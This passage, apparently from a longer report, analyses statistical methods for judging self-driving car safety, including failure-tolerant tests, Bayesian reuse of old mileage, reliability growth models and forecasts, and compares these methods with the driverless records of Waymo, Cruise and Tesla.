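### Tests that allow some failures

Another drawback of the zero-failure test is that good cars often fail it. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three fatalities in 275 million miles, so it has only a 5 percent chance of passing. A car twice as safe has a 22 percent chance, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

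Allowing some failures helps, as long as the company sets the number and the mileage in advance. A test that allows five failures has to be about 3.5 times as long as one that allows none to keep the same 95% confidence, but a car with half the permitted failure rate then has a 57% chance of passing instead of 22%.

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, work out how to choose such a plan for events that happen repeatedly to the same vehicle. Their failures are disengagements, which are common enough for a test of a few months. A plan specifies the number of cars, the days each one drives and the maximum number of failures. They judge each plan by its length and three probabilities:

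- **Consumer's risk** is the probability that a car that passed is in fact worse than the buyer or regulator can accept.
- **Producer's risk** is the probability that a car that failed is in fact good enough.
- **Acceptance probability** is the probability that the car passes at all.

Zheng and colleagues assume that each car drives 210 miles per day. They treat more than one disengagement per about 13,000 miles as unacceptable, and fewer than one per 16,000 as good enough. They keep only plans with a consumer's risk of at most 8.6 percent, then discard any plan if another is at least as good on length, producer's risk and acceptance probability, and better on at least one of them. The table shows some of the remaining plans for a car whose disengagement rate stays constant.

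| Failures allowed | Vehicle-days | Approximate miles | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 687 | 144,000 | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| 15 | 965 | 203,000 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
| 21 | 1,302 | 273,000 | 9.9% | 76.3% |
| 50 | 2,833 | 595,000 | just under 2% | over 90% |

A zero-failure plan with the same consumer's risk is much shorter, but the car has only about a 25 percent chance of passing, and the producer's risk is about 31 percent. Longer tests are fairer to the developer but cost more. Zheng and colleagues also plan tests for cars that improve during testing, which requires a model of that improvement.

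These plans are much less strict than the zero-failure test, despite the low consumer's risk. A car at the unacceptable rate would have about 21 disengagements in 1,302 vehicle-days, so it would pass the 21-failure test about 57 percent of the time. A car at the limit passes a zero-failure test at 95% confidence only 5 percent of the time.

The difference comes from the prior, which Zheng and colleagues base on disengagement reports from 2017 to 2019, mainly Waymo's. The consumer's risk is at most about 15 percent in every plan they consider, which suggests that the earlier data had already made an unacceptable rate unlikely. Such a test can confirm that a car still performs as it did before, but it would be a poor first test of a car with no record or one whose earlier reports left out many takeovers. Because the test counts disengagements as failures, passing it would not show that the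 unsupervised harm rate is low.

### What an old record is worth after an update or a move

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update the software during the trial and then want to use the record to support service in a new city. They may never have enough miles if they discard the old ones after every change, but adding old and new miles together assumes that the change did no harm.

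Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover the cases in between. They use two unknown fatality rates, one for the old setting and one for the new. A setting can be a city or a software version, since the mathematics is the same for both. The analyst states two beliefs: the probability θ that the car meets its design goal in the old setting, and the probability φ that it is no worse in the new one.

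With θ at 90 percent, suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in the old setting without a fatality, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers there. The clean miles it still has to drive in the new setting depend heavily on φ:

- If φ is 100 percent, the car needs no more miles, because the old record counts in full.
- If φ is 99 percent, it needs about 19 million.
- If φ is 80 percent, it needs about 170 million according to Zhao and colleagues, or 177 million if one works through their formula.

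The last figure looks absurd. The car needed only 69 million miles in the old setting, where it started with no record. It needs more than twice as many in the new setting, even though it now has a long clean record and the assessor believes the new setting is probably no worse.

The least favorable prior explains why. It has three possibilities, shown here for φ at 80 percent.

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million clean miles in the old setting |
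|---|---|---|
| The car just meets its goal in both settings | 70% | 74% |
| It just misses the human rate in both | 10% | 5% |
| It is nearly perfect in the old setting but just misses the human rate in the new one | 20% | 21% |

The old miles halve the probability that the car is bad in both settings. But they don't reduce the probability in the last row, because a car that is nearly perfect in the old city would have a clean record there. Only driving in the new city can test that possibility. The analyst therefore starts in the new city with 74 percent confidence, compared with 90 percent at the start in the old city.

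The paradox arises because the analyst has dropped a belief. In the old setting, the analyst was 90 percent confident that the car met its design goal. For the new setting, the analyst states only that the car is probably no worse than before. If the engineering evidence also supports 90 percent confidence that the car meets the goal in the new setting, the analyst should include that belief too. An extra belief can only rule out possible priors, so it cannot make the worst case worse, and the requirement would be at most 69 million miles.

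More driving in the old city is a poor substitute for driving in the new one. With φ at 80 percent, the requirement in the new city reaches its minimum of about 161 million miles after 358 million clean miles in the old city. Beyond that it slowly rises, because a longer clean record makes it more likely that the car is nearly perfect in the old city. Under the least favorable prior, this counts partly against the car, since a car that is nearly perfect there fails in the new city. A regulator would not need to take the rise literally, because it results from assuming the worst. But the minimum reflects a real problem, because evidence from one place cannot settle whether it applies to another.

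With φ at 99 percent, about 93 million clean miles in the old setting would be enough for both, so raising φ is worth the effort. For a software update, a developer can rerun the new version on a library of situations that earlier versions handled correctly, and simulate it at length before release. For a new city, the developer can compare the roads, traffic and weather with those of places where it has already driven. Neither kind of evidence easily raises φ to 99 percent, because a comparison covers only the differences that somebody thought to check.

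Doubts also add up over repeated updates. If a developer is 99 percent sure that each of ten updates made the car no worse, it can be only about 90 percent sure of all ten together. At that level of confidence, the new version needs about 117 million miles of its own. A developer that releases updates every few weeks would never drive enough miles on one version to meet this standard, at least for fatalities.

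### California's list of changes

California's rules for commercial service treat a move to another city very differently from a software update. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs an amended permit before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- operates on a new type of road
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
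- operates in a new area
- removes a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- adds a new make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of service

For an amendment, the company has to submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. Driving 25,000 miles without a harmful event only limits the harm rate to about one event every 8,300 miles. As with the original permit, the mileage is weak evidence. The DMV therefore has to rely on the company's argument that the old record still applies, which amounts to an argument for a high φ.

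The list of changes that require an amended permit does not include software updates. Under this list, a company could replace its entire driving system without amending its permit, as long as the cars kept to the same roads, speeds, areas and hours. It would need an amendment to run the old software for one extra hour in the evening, even though the new software could easily be the bigger risk in Zhao and colleagues' model.

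There is a reasonable case for leaving most updates out. Many of them fix safety problems, and the DMV requires companies to certify that they will make updates needed to improve safety. If every fix had to wait for 25,000 test miles and an official review, cars would stay on the road with known faults for longer. The DMV can also restrict a service later if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk.

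The argument is much weaker for a major rewrite, such as replacing hand-written rules with a neural network. A regulator could require evidence that the new version is no worse before a change of that size, but not before routine fixes. Defining a major change would be hard, since a small edit to the code can alter a car's behavior more than a large one. Even so, a company claiming readiness should state which software version drove the miles and why those miles still count for the version now on the road.

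## Extrapolating a falling intervention rate to a date

The intervention rate usually falls during a trial as developers find and fix faults. A *reliability growth model* describes this fall with a formula, which an analyst can extrapolate to estimate when the rate will reach a given limit. Engineers used such models for military equipment and ordinary software long before anyone tested self-driving cars.

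### The power law

One of the simplest growth models is the power law, also called the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model:

N = a × M^b

N is the expected number of events in the first M miles, a sets the scale, and b determines how quickly events become rarer. The event rate is constant if b is 1 and falls as miles accumulate if b is below 1.

The current rate is the slope of this curve:

dN/dM = a × b × M^(b−1) = b × N/M

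The current rate is therefore b times the average rate so far. Suppose a car has needed 500 interventions in 2 million miles, or one every 4,000 miles on average. If b is 0.5, it now needs one every 8,000 miles.

An analyst can estimate b by plotting the running total of events against miles, with both axes logarithmic. The power law then gives a straight line with slope b. For example, if a car had 100 interventions in its first 100,000 miles and a total of 316 by the end of its first million, b is 0.5.

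Cutting the current rate by a factor F requires multiplying the accumulated miles by F^(1/(1−b)). Small differences in b have a huge effect on the result:

| b | Accumulated miles for a tenfold improvement | Accumulated miles for a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 times as many | 720 times as many |
| 0.5 | 100 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| 0.7 | 2,150 times as many | 4.6 million times as many |

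For the car with 2 million miles, a hundredfold improvement would take 1.4 billion miles if b is 0.3, 20 billion if b is 0.5, and 9 trillion if b is 0.7.

Estimating b precisely enough to extrapolate takes many events. If 20 events give an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.74. Across that interval, the miles needed for a hundredfold improvement range from about 760 times to more than 50 million times the accumulated miles. With 500 events, the interval narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54, but the multiplier still ranges from about 4,700 to 24,000. These intervals also assume that the power law is exactly right.

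*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2025) uses the power law to estimate how far self-driving cars must drive to reach one death per 100 million miles. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, gets 4 trillion miles if b is 0.5 and about 10^21 miles if b is 0.7. He chose these values of b for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The exponent in his paper equals 1 − b because it describes how fast the rate falls.

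The answer depends just as heavily on the starting failure rate. Perrone's example uses 0.01 failures per mile, but he considers 0.0001 plausible for a more mature system. With b at 0.5, that change alone cuts the required distance from 4 trillion miles to 400 million. The calculation is too sensitive to its assumptions to provide a date, though it can show which of them matter.

### From miles to dates

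Perrone converts miles into years by dividing by the number of miles a company can drive or simulate each year. At a billion miles a year, 100 billion miles takes a century. This assumes the fleet never grows, which would have been badly wrong for Tesla.

Tesla owners drove about 6 million miles with FSD in 2021, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Their yearly mileage rose to 80 million in 2022 and 670 million in 2023, then to 2.25 billion the year after and 4.25 billion in 2025. Growth slowed each year, from thirteenfold in 2022 to eightfold, threefold and then almost twofold. Someone who assumed at the end of 2023 that mileage would keep growing at that year's rate would have predicted about 47 billion miles for 2025, eleven times the actual figure.

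A forecast made at the start of 2026 could easily have erred in the other direction, by predicting too late a date. The fleet was then driving 14 million miles a day, and at that pace it would have reached a total of 10 billion miles in July. It reached that total in early May because daily mileage had doubled to about 29 million by late April, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

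If accumulated miles grow by a constant percentage each year, the power law gives these times for a hundredfold improvement:

| Yearly growth in accumulated miles | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 29 years | 41 years | 69 years |
| Doubling | 9 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| Quadrupling | 5 years | 7 years | 11 years |

The value of b matters less when accumulated miles grow quickly. The required miles differ by a factor of 14 between b = 0.3 and b = 0.5, but a fleet that doubles its accumulated miles every year covers that difference in about four years. The growth rate then matters at least as much as b, and it depends on sales, prices and free trials as well as engineering.

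When the rate reaches the limit, the company still has to demonstrate that it has. Perrone therefore adds a final zero-failure test with a safety factor of two, which takes 844 million miles in his example. Tesla's customers drive that far in a month, but they supervise the car, so their miles do not directly test it driving alone. Waymo's driverless fleet, at four million miles a week, would need about four years. Perrone then adds several more years for production and regulatory approval.

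### Fits to California's disengagement reports

*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) tested two growth models on the disengagement reports from Waymo and Cruise. By then, Waymo had driven more than 1.4 million test miles in California and Cruise about 141,000.

Merkel's more successful model, called Musa-Okumoto, assumes that the disengagement rate falls by the same percentage with every event, as engineers learn from it and fix the fault. After M miles the rate is

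λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θM)

where λ₀ is the starting rate and θ measures how much each event helps. Once M is large, the rate is roughly inversely proportional to miles, so a hundredfold improvement takes about 100 times the miles. That is far more optimistic than the 10,000 times from a power law with b at 0.5. The other model, called Gompertz, is more optimistic still in the long run. It assumes that the total number of disengagements will level off at a fixed number, however far the cars drive.

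The Musa-Okumoto curve typically differed from the recorded running total by about 2.5 disengagements for each company. The Gompertz curve differed by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and used them to predict the rest. The fitting software could not find a plausible Gompertz curve from the shorter records. Musa-Okumoto did fairly well, with errors of 2.9 for Waymo and 2.8 for Cruise, although it predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise.

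A running total is easy to forecast because most of it has already happened. If a company has had 500 disengagements and a model predicts 10 more, but 15 occur, the predicted total is off by only 1 percent even though the model missed a third of the new events. Merkel also warns that California miles may be a poor measure of the work that went into the software. Waymo was also running simulations, using a private test track and moving much of its road testing to Arizona.

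In 2019, Zhao and colleagues took a more cautious approach, applying eight growth models, including the power law, to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months without assuming that any of them was accurate. After each disengagement, they used every model to predict how far the cars would drive before the next one. The reports gave only monthly totals, so they placed the disengagements at random within each month and checked whether the placement affected the results.

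They then checked whether each model's probabilities were right. If a model gives a 30 percent chance that the next disengagement will come within 3,000 miles, and similar predictions come true half the time, the model is too optimistic. *Recalibration* corrects this by treating the model's 30 percent as 50 percent from then on. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Recalibration removed most of this bias and brought their predictions closer together.

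At the end of the data, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, the average distance is about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. The method had performed well at short-range forecasting, but Waymo's test fleet covered 7,500 miles in about two days, so this success is little evidence that the method can forecast several years ahead.

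### Four companies and an uncertain trend

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* covers Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. It adjusts for miles driven but fits the intervention rate against calendar time, which avoids converting miles into dates. Gompertz fitted Waymo and Cruise best among the standard formulas, a Weibull curve fitted Pony.ai best, and Zoox's rate was flat.

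The disengagement rates of the other three fell. Pony.ai's fitted rate dropped from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.1, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. The study did not hold back any data to test its forecasts.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same data by month. Hong also co-wrote the earlier study. They found that the monthly counts varied more than expected under a Poisson model, about twice as much for Waymo and three times as much for Pony.ai. This can happen when disengagements cluster or a company changes its routes. Allowing for the extra variation makes the trends less certain. The table gives their estimates of the monthly change, with intervals and times calculated from their slopes and standard errors.

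| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval | Time to a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2% | −5% to +1% | 18 years (7 years to never) |
| Cruise | 154 | −7% | −9% to −5% | 5 years (4 to 8) |
| Pony.ai | 43 | −14% | −20% to −6% | 3 years (2 to 6) |
| Zoox | 58 | +1% | −4% to +5% | never (10 years to never) |

Two years of data and 224 events were not enough to show whether Waymo's rate was falling. Pan and colleagues conclude that it was right to keep monitoring Waymo and not to report progress. The decline was clear for Cruise and Pony.ai, but the last column is meaningful only if that decline continued at the same pace for years.

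### Checking the curves against 2025

California's figures for 2025 provide a rough test of these trends. Waymo's fitted rate had fallen to about one disengagement every 20,000 miles by the end of 2019, but in 2025 it reported one every 19,234 miles, almost the same rate. Zoox's rate had been flat at about one every 1,700 miles, but by 2025 it had improved about 36-fold, to one every 60,682 miles.

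Extending the 2021 study's Gompertz curve for Waymo gives about two disengagements over the 3.3 million test miles the company drove in 2025, but Waymo reported 174. A Musa-Okumoto curve that fell from one disengagement every 10,000 miles in 2017 to one every 20,000 in 2019 would have predicted about 70.

The two formulas fitted Waymo's original data almost equally well. On a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters, Gompertz scored 2,769.70 and Musa-Okumoto 2,769.78, where lower is better. That difference is too small to favor either formula, but their forecasts for 2025 differ by a factor of more than 30.

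This comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The reports leave out Waymo's driverless service, and Waymo's remaining test cars may have had harder driving to do, so its technology surely improved more than its disengagement rate did. But success often leads a company to change what it tests, so a forecaster can't treat this case as a rare exception.

A curve fitted to disengagements also cannot predict whether a company will stop before it reaches the forecast date. Cruise's trend pointed to a hundredfold improvement by early 2025, but General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi program in December 2024.

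### Why a good fit does not justify removing the driver

Zhao and colleagues argue against using growth models to decide whether a car is safe enough, even if the models have forecast well. The decision concerns the current software, and the latest update may have broken the trend. The model has no information about such a break until the next event.

The rarer an event is, the longer it takes to notice that an update has made it more frequent. Suppose a test fleet drives 4,000 miles a day and an update makes both disengagements and serious crashes ten times as frequent. If disengagements go from one every 10,000 miles to one every 1,000, the company will probably notice within a day. If serious crashes go from one every 10 million miles to one every million, the fleet will take 250 days on average to have its first one. Growth models are therefore least useful for rare, serious events.

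The takeover rate may fall without any change in how often the car would cause harm unsupervised. Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times in a million miles, and 10 of those takeovers prevent harm. Engineers then fix the jerky braking that caused 900 of the other takeovers. Takeovers fall by 90 percent, but without a driver the car would still cause 10 harmful events per million miles. A growth model fitted to all takeovers would show a tenfold improvement.

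Merkel considers it plausible that disengagements fall roughly in step with the crashes the car would have caused without a driver. But he cites an earlier analysis in which Waymo's accidents rose in proportion to its miles through 2017, while its disengagements became much rarer. He explains this by saying that safety drivers had prevented many accidents and that other motorists were to blame for some of the rest. He may well be right, but if so, neither accident counts nor disengagement counts directly measure how the car would perform without a driver.

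One possible remedy is to fit the model only to takeovers that would have ended in harm, as judged by replay or expert review. But this leaves far fewer events. Waymo's 2019 data include only 29 simulated contacts, so an estimate of b from them would be very uncertain.

Growth models are more useful for planning. A company that expects one disengagement every 8,000 miles next month can decide how many cars and engineers it needs. If disengagements come much more often than forecast, it can check whether an update went wrong. These uses need only short-range forecasts of a common event, and the company can correct its mistakes quickly.

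Zhao and colleagues also see a use for forecasts as priors in conservative Bayesian inference. But a prior for safety would have to concern harmful events, and it is hard to check whether a model's high-confidence predictions are reliable. Even with 528 forecasts, only about five outcomes should fall outside a model's 99 percent range, too few to distinguish a good model from one that is wrong twice as often as it should be. A company could more reasonably use a forecast to justify a modest prior and rely mainly on the test miles for evidence.

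### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, has a simpler rule for how reliability improves. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress is a "march of nines" and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and so on.

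If work means miles driven, Karpathy's rule is much more optimistic than either growth model. If it means finding and fixing failures, the rule is close to Musa-Okumoto, which requires the same number of fixes for each tenfold improvement. But failures become ten times rarer with each nine, so each nine eventually takes about ten times as many miles as the one before. Under a power law with b at 0.5, it takes 100 times as many.

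Karpathy estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. A car that completes 90 percent of its 10-mile trips without a failure has roughly one failure every 100 miles. At Tesla's pace, reaching one failure every 200,000 to 500,000 miles, the range of the human crash benchmarks, would take between three and four more nines, or about 5 to 9 years. Reaching the human fatality rate would take six more nines, or 10 to 15 years.

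The main difficulty with this calculation is that a failed trip, a crash and a death are different events. Most failures do not end in a crash, so a car could match the human crash rate with fewer nines. Karpathy also did not say what unit his percentages refer to. A car that drives 99 percent of miles without failing is much worse than one that completes 99 percent of trips without failing.

His rule is still a useful correction to judging by demonstrations. Around 2014, Karpathy took a Waymo ride that seemed perfect and thought the technology was very close to ready. One flawless ride is weak evidence of readiness, because a car that fails on one trip in ten will complete a single trip without failing 90 percent of the time.

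### Tesla's 10 billion miles

In January 2026, Elon Musk said that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* reported. He meant that rare situations appear only after a huge amount of driving. According to a comment on Electrek, his previous figure was 6 billion miles, which Tesla's fleet passed in the second half of 2025.

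Tesla passed the new threshold of 10 billion miles in May. Carscoops reported a total of 10.03 billion, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, but customers' cars still needed a supervisor. This does not strictly refute Musk, because he spoke of training data rather than supervised miles and did not promise a release on the day Tesla reached the threshold. A company may also need months to train on the data and test the result. But reaching 10 billion miles was not enough by itself to make the cars ready.

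The power law suggests why this threshold was a poor predictor. Tesla's total was about 7.3 billion miles at the start of 2026. By 10 billion miles, the failure rate would fall by about 15 percent if b is 0.5, or 20 percent if b is 0.3. That would make the cars ready only if they had been almost ready in January. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth of its January level would take a total of about 730 billion miles if b is 0.5, or 200 billion if b is 0.3.

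However, Tesla's software may improve faster than its mileage grows. In volunteers' records, miles per critical disengagement rose more than fourfold between the summer of 2025 and version 14.2, while accumulated miles roughly doubled at most. Under a power law, the disengagement rate can never fall faster than miles accumulate. Some of the apparent gain may come from different volunteers logging different drives, but new model designs and better training can also produce large improvements without many new miles.

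Waymo's history also suggests that no fixed mileage makes a car ready. In 2019 and 2020 it was running some cars without a human driver in part of the Phoenix area, after far fewer than 10 billion miles. Kothari reported that its cars had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by December 2026, which is still a small fraction of Tesla's supervised total. Waymo uses different sensors and restricts where its cars drive, so a threshold for one company's technology and operating domain may be irrelevant to another's.

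### Paul Christiano's bets

Scored forecasts of driverless service are more informative than vague claims because the forecaster states an event, a date and a probability in advance. In early 2016, for example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets.

Christiano lost the bets. By his account, Phoenix was the first city that might have met the standard, in 2022, and service in San Francisco was close to opening to the public when the bets came due. He had given the event a 60 percent chance in April 2016 and less than 50 percent by 2018. He later thought 30 to 40 percent would have been reasonable on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

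The outcome is only modest evidence for that judgment. A forecaster who said 60 percent gave the actual result a 40 percent chance, while one who said 10 percent gave it a 90 percent chance. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favor the second forecaster by about two to one. The dozen bets add almost no further evidence, because they all depended on much the same event.

Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours looking into self-driving and did not extrapolate a failure rate. He argued that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from current limitations. The people he consulted, including some who worked on self-driving cars, thought his odds were too high. He concluded that he should give more weight to skeptical expectations, and that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than it looks from outside. But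 he called this a small update, since anyone who bets at even odds should expect to lose often.

After losing, Christiano forecast in 2023 that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities in two and a half years, around the start of 2026. This was his median estimate. By November 2026, Waymo had 13 operating areas. Some may not meet his definition, but his estimate was probably close. When he made this forecast, he could see a working service in Phoenix and companies preparing to open in other cities, which may have been more useful for forecasting than anything in the disengagement reports.

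Christiano and Karpathy disagree about how far the slow progress of self-driving cars applies to other AI systems. Christiano thinks driving depends unusually heavily on constant vigilance, whereas a software engineer can run tests and check the work before anyone relies on it. Karpathy thinks software for real use has the same problem as driving, because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. If Christiano is right, a software agent may need fewer nines of reliability before it can work alone, provided its checks catch serious mistakes.

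## What happened when the supervisors were removed

Once a company takes the safety driver out of its cars, anyone with its mileage and crash reports can count the harm that replay and grading can only estimate. Waymo, Cruise and Tesla have all carried passengers in the United States with nobody on board to step in. Each left some records from before and after the change, so we can check whether the earlier records would have predicted what happened later.

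### Waymo's takeover rate and its driverless service

At the end of 2015, Waymo gave what it describes as the world's first truly self-driving ride on public roads. Its California test drivers were then taking over for safety reasons about once every 1,250 miles, according to Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning*. At that rate, less than 1 percent of 10-mile rides would need a takeover, so Waymo could give one ride without a test driver years before it could run a driverless service.

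By 2018, Waymo was reporting one disengagement every 11,017 miles. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The 2018 figure alone could have supported predictions that the cars would have injury crashes much more often or much less often than human drivers. If one takeover in ten had prevented an injury crash, the cars without supervisors would have had one about every 110,000 miles, more than twice as often as human drivers in Waymo's cities. If one takeover in a thousand had, they would have had one every 11 million miles, about one-fortieth as often as human drivers.

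The result fell between the two. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. That means Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. About three of their crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

### Checking the replayed takeovers

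Waymo's 2019 testing near Phoenix allows a better check, because the company simulated what would have happened without the takeovers. The actual and simulated crashes together included eight severe enough to set off an airbag in 6.1 million miles. The table compares that estimated rate with the driverless record through June 2026.

| Airbag crashes per million miles | Estimate from 2019 testing | Driverless service | Human benchmark |
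|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.31 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Rear-end | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The estimate was too pessimistic. Without drivers, the cars have had 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles in Phoenix, well below the estimate's 95% interval of about 0.6 to 2.6. Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix alone is 1.32, almost the same as the estimate, so a reader in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that the cars were about as safe as people.

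Most of the error came from crashes between vehicles that were crossing or turning. The test operators had prevented nearly all of these, so that part of the estimate depended on simulation. Waymo's software may have improved at junctions, perhaps because engineers learned from the replays what to fix. The simulated drivers may also have been worse than real ones at getting out of the way. The public data are not enough to separate these explanations, and the later miles come from more cities and newer software.

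The estimate understated the system's readiness, an error that delays a service rather than hurting people, as overstating it would have. In 2020 nobody outside Waymo could have known which way the estimate was wrong.

An independent analysis supports the driverless result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

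Waymo's own comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles. The cars later kept entering construction zones on freeways. Waymo also considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Cruise's strong record and its suspension

Cruise told California that its test drivers had disengaged the self-driving system nine times in about 863,000 miles in the year to November 2022, or once every 96,000 miles. Waymo reported about one disengagement every 17,000 miles for the same year. By this measure, Cruise was more than five times better, and it was already carrying passengers in San Francisco without drivers.

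On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, in part because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information.

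Supervised testing was unlikely to reveal this failure. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without a software fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of seeing one in 863,000 miles was about 1 to 8 percent.

Even if the same collision had happened during testing, the record would probably have missed the worst part, which was the software pulling the car over after the crash. A safety driver who has just hit someone stops the car and gets out, so the log would show only a crash and a takeover. An engineer could find the fault by replaying the moments after the crash, but only by checking what the car would do next. Engineers normally use replay to check whether the car would have hit anything in the first place.

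Cruise's takeover rate also did not reflect how much remote help its driverless cars were using. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff assisted the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Many of the cars' requests for help may have been precautionary, but the service depended on people far more than a rate of one disengagement every 96,000 miles implied.

None of this shows that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. IIHS attributes 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise for 2021 to 2024, but it had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The takeover record may have been a fair guide to ordinary driving. Cruise lost its permits because of how a car behaved after a crash and what the company told regulators about it, and a takeover rate doesn't measure either.

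### Tesla's year with monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each carrying a safety monitor. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by mid-January 2026 the cars had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and had 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles. The 95% interval runs from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash.

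Gioino compared this with two crash rates for human drivers. Tesla's own figure was one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which made the robotaxis' rate four times as high. Federal data gave about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which made it more than eight times as high. Electrek called the record "particularly damning" because every car had a monitor who could intervene.

Both comparisons exaggerate the gap. Tesla counts a collision only if it sets off an airbag or changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (about 5 mph), as Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* explains. In two of the 14 robotaxi crashes, a car backed into something at 1 or 2 mph, which would not have counted under Tesla's definition.

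The federal figure has a different problem because it counts crashes, and a crash usually involves more than one vehicle, as Waymo notes in explaining its own benchmarks. In 2022 there was one police-reported crash for every 540,000 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle for every 304,000. A robotaxi company reports each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. The same correction lowers the estimate that includes unreported crashes from 200,000 miles to about 110,000.

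Against that last figure, Tesla's robotaxis with monitors on board crashed about twice as often as human drivers. That is a poor result, but much less dramatic than the headlines, and most of the crashes happened at low speed. Tesla first reported that a 2-mile-per-hour collision in July 2025 caused only property damage, but later amended the report to add that someone had gone to the hospital.

There is no public record of how often the monitors stepped in. The closest substitute was the volunteers' record for customers' cars, which showed 340 miles per critical disengagement in the month after the service opened. Outsiders therefore had data on the crashes that monitors failed to prevent, but lacked the data on takeovers needed to estimate what the cars would have done alone.

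### Taking the monitors out in stages

Tesla began giving robotaxi rides in Austin without an onboard monitor on January 22, 2026. At first, staff in other cars followed at least some of the robotaxis. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes a passenger's video of these chase cars. If the people in them were watching continuously and could stop the robotaxi, those miles were still supervised. Tesla's total of driverless miles also starts on January 22 and may include them.

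Hurd also describes a software change that made takeover counts harder to interpret. Earlier versions of FSD handed control to the driver as soon as they ran into an error, but a new version kept trying to recover by itself. That month a Tesla drove from Los Angeles to New York without any human takeover, and the recovery feature triggered twice on the way. Without that feature, the drive would have had at least two disengagements.

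The change may be a real improvement, since a driverless car has to recover from its own errors. But it removes handovers started by the car from the count, whether or not each recovery is safe. One trip of nearly 3,000 miles without a takeover is only enough evidence to rule out takeover rates above about one every 1,000 miles.

Tesla kept most monitors until the summer. According to Teslarati, Tesla removed them from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. California's permit rules still require monitors there. Total driverless mileage rose from 380,000 miles in late July to one million by September 3. Cars ran only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at that point, and Tesla said it needed the next software module to offer service around the clock.

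Removing supervisors in stages limits the damage if the company is wrong about the system's readiness. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles. A car ten times worse would have one every 500,000 miles, so the first 50,000 miles without a driver would carry a 10 percent chance of such a crash. Because even a car that bad would probably finish this stage without a serious crash, a clean first stage is weak evidence about the serious crash rate. It can quickly reveal common problems, such as cars that get stuck or clip mirrors.

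### Tesla's crashes without monitors

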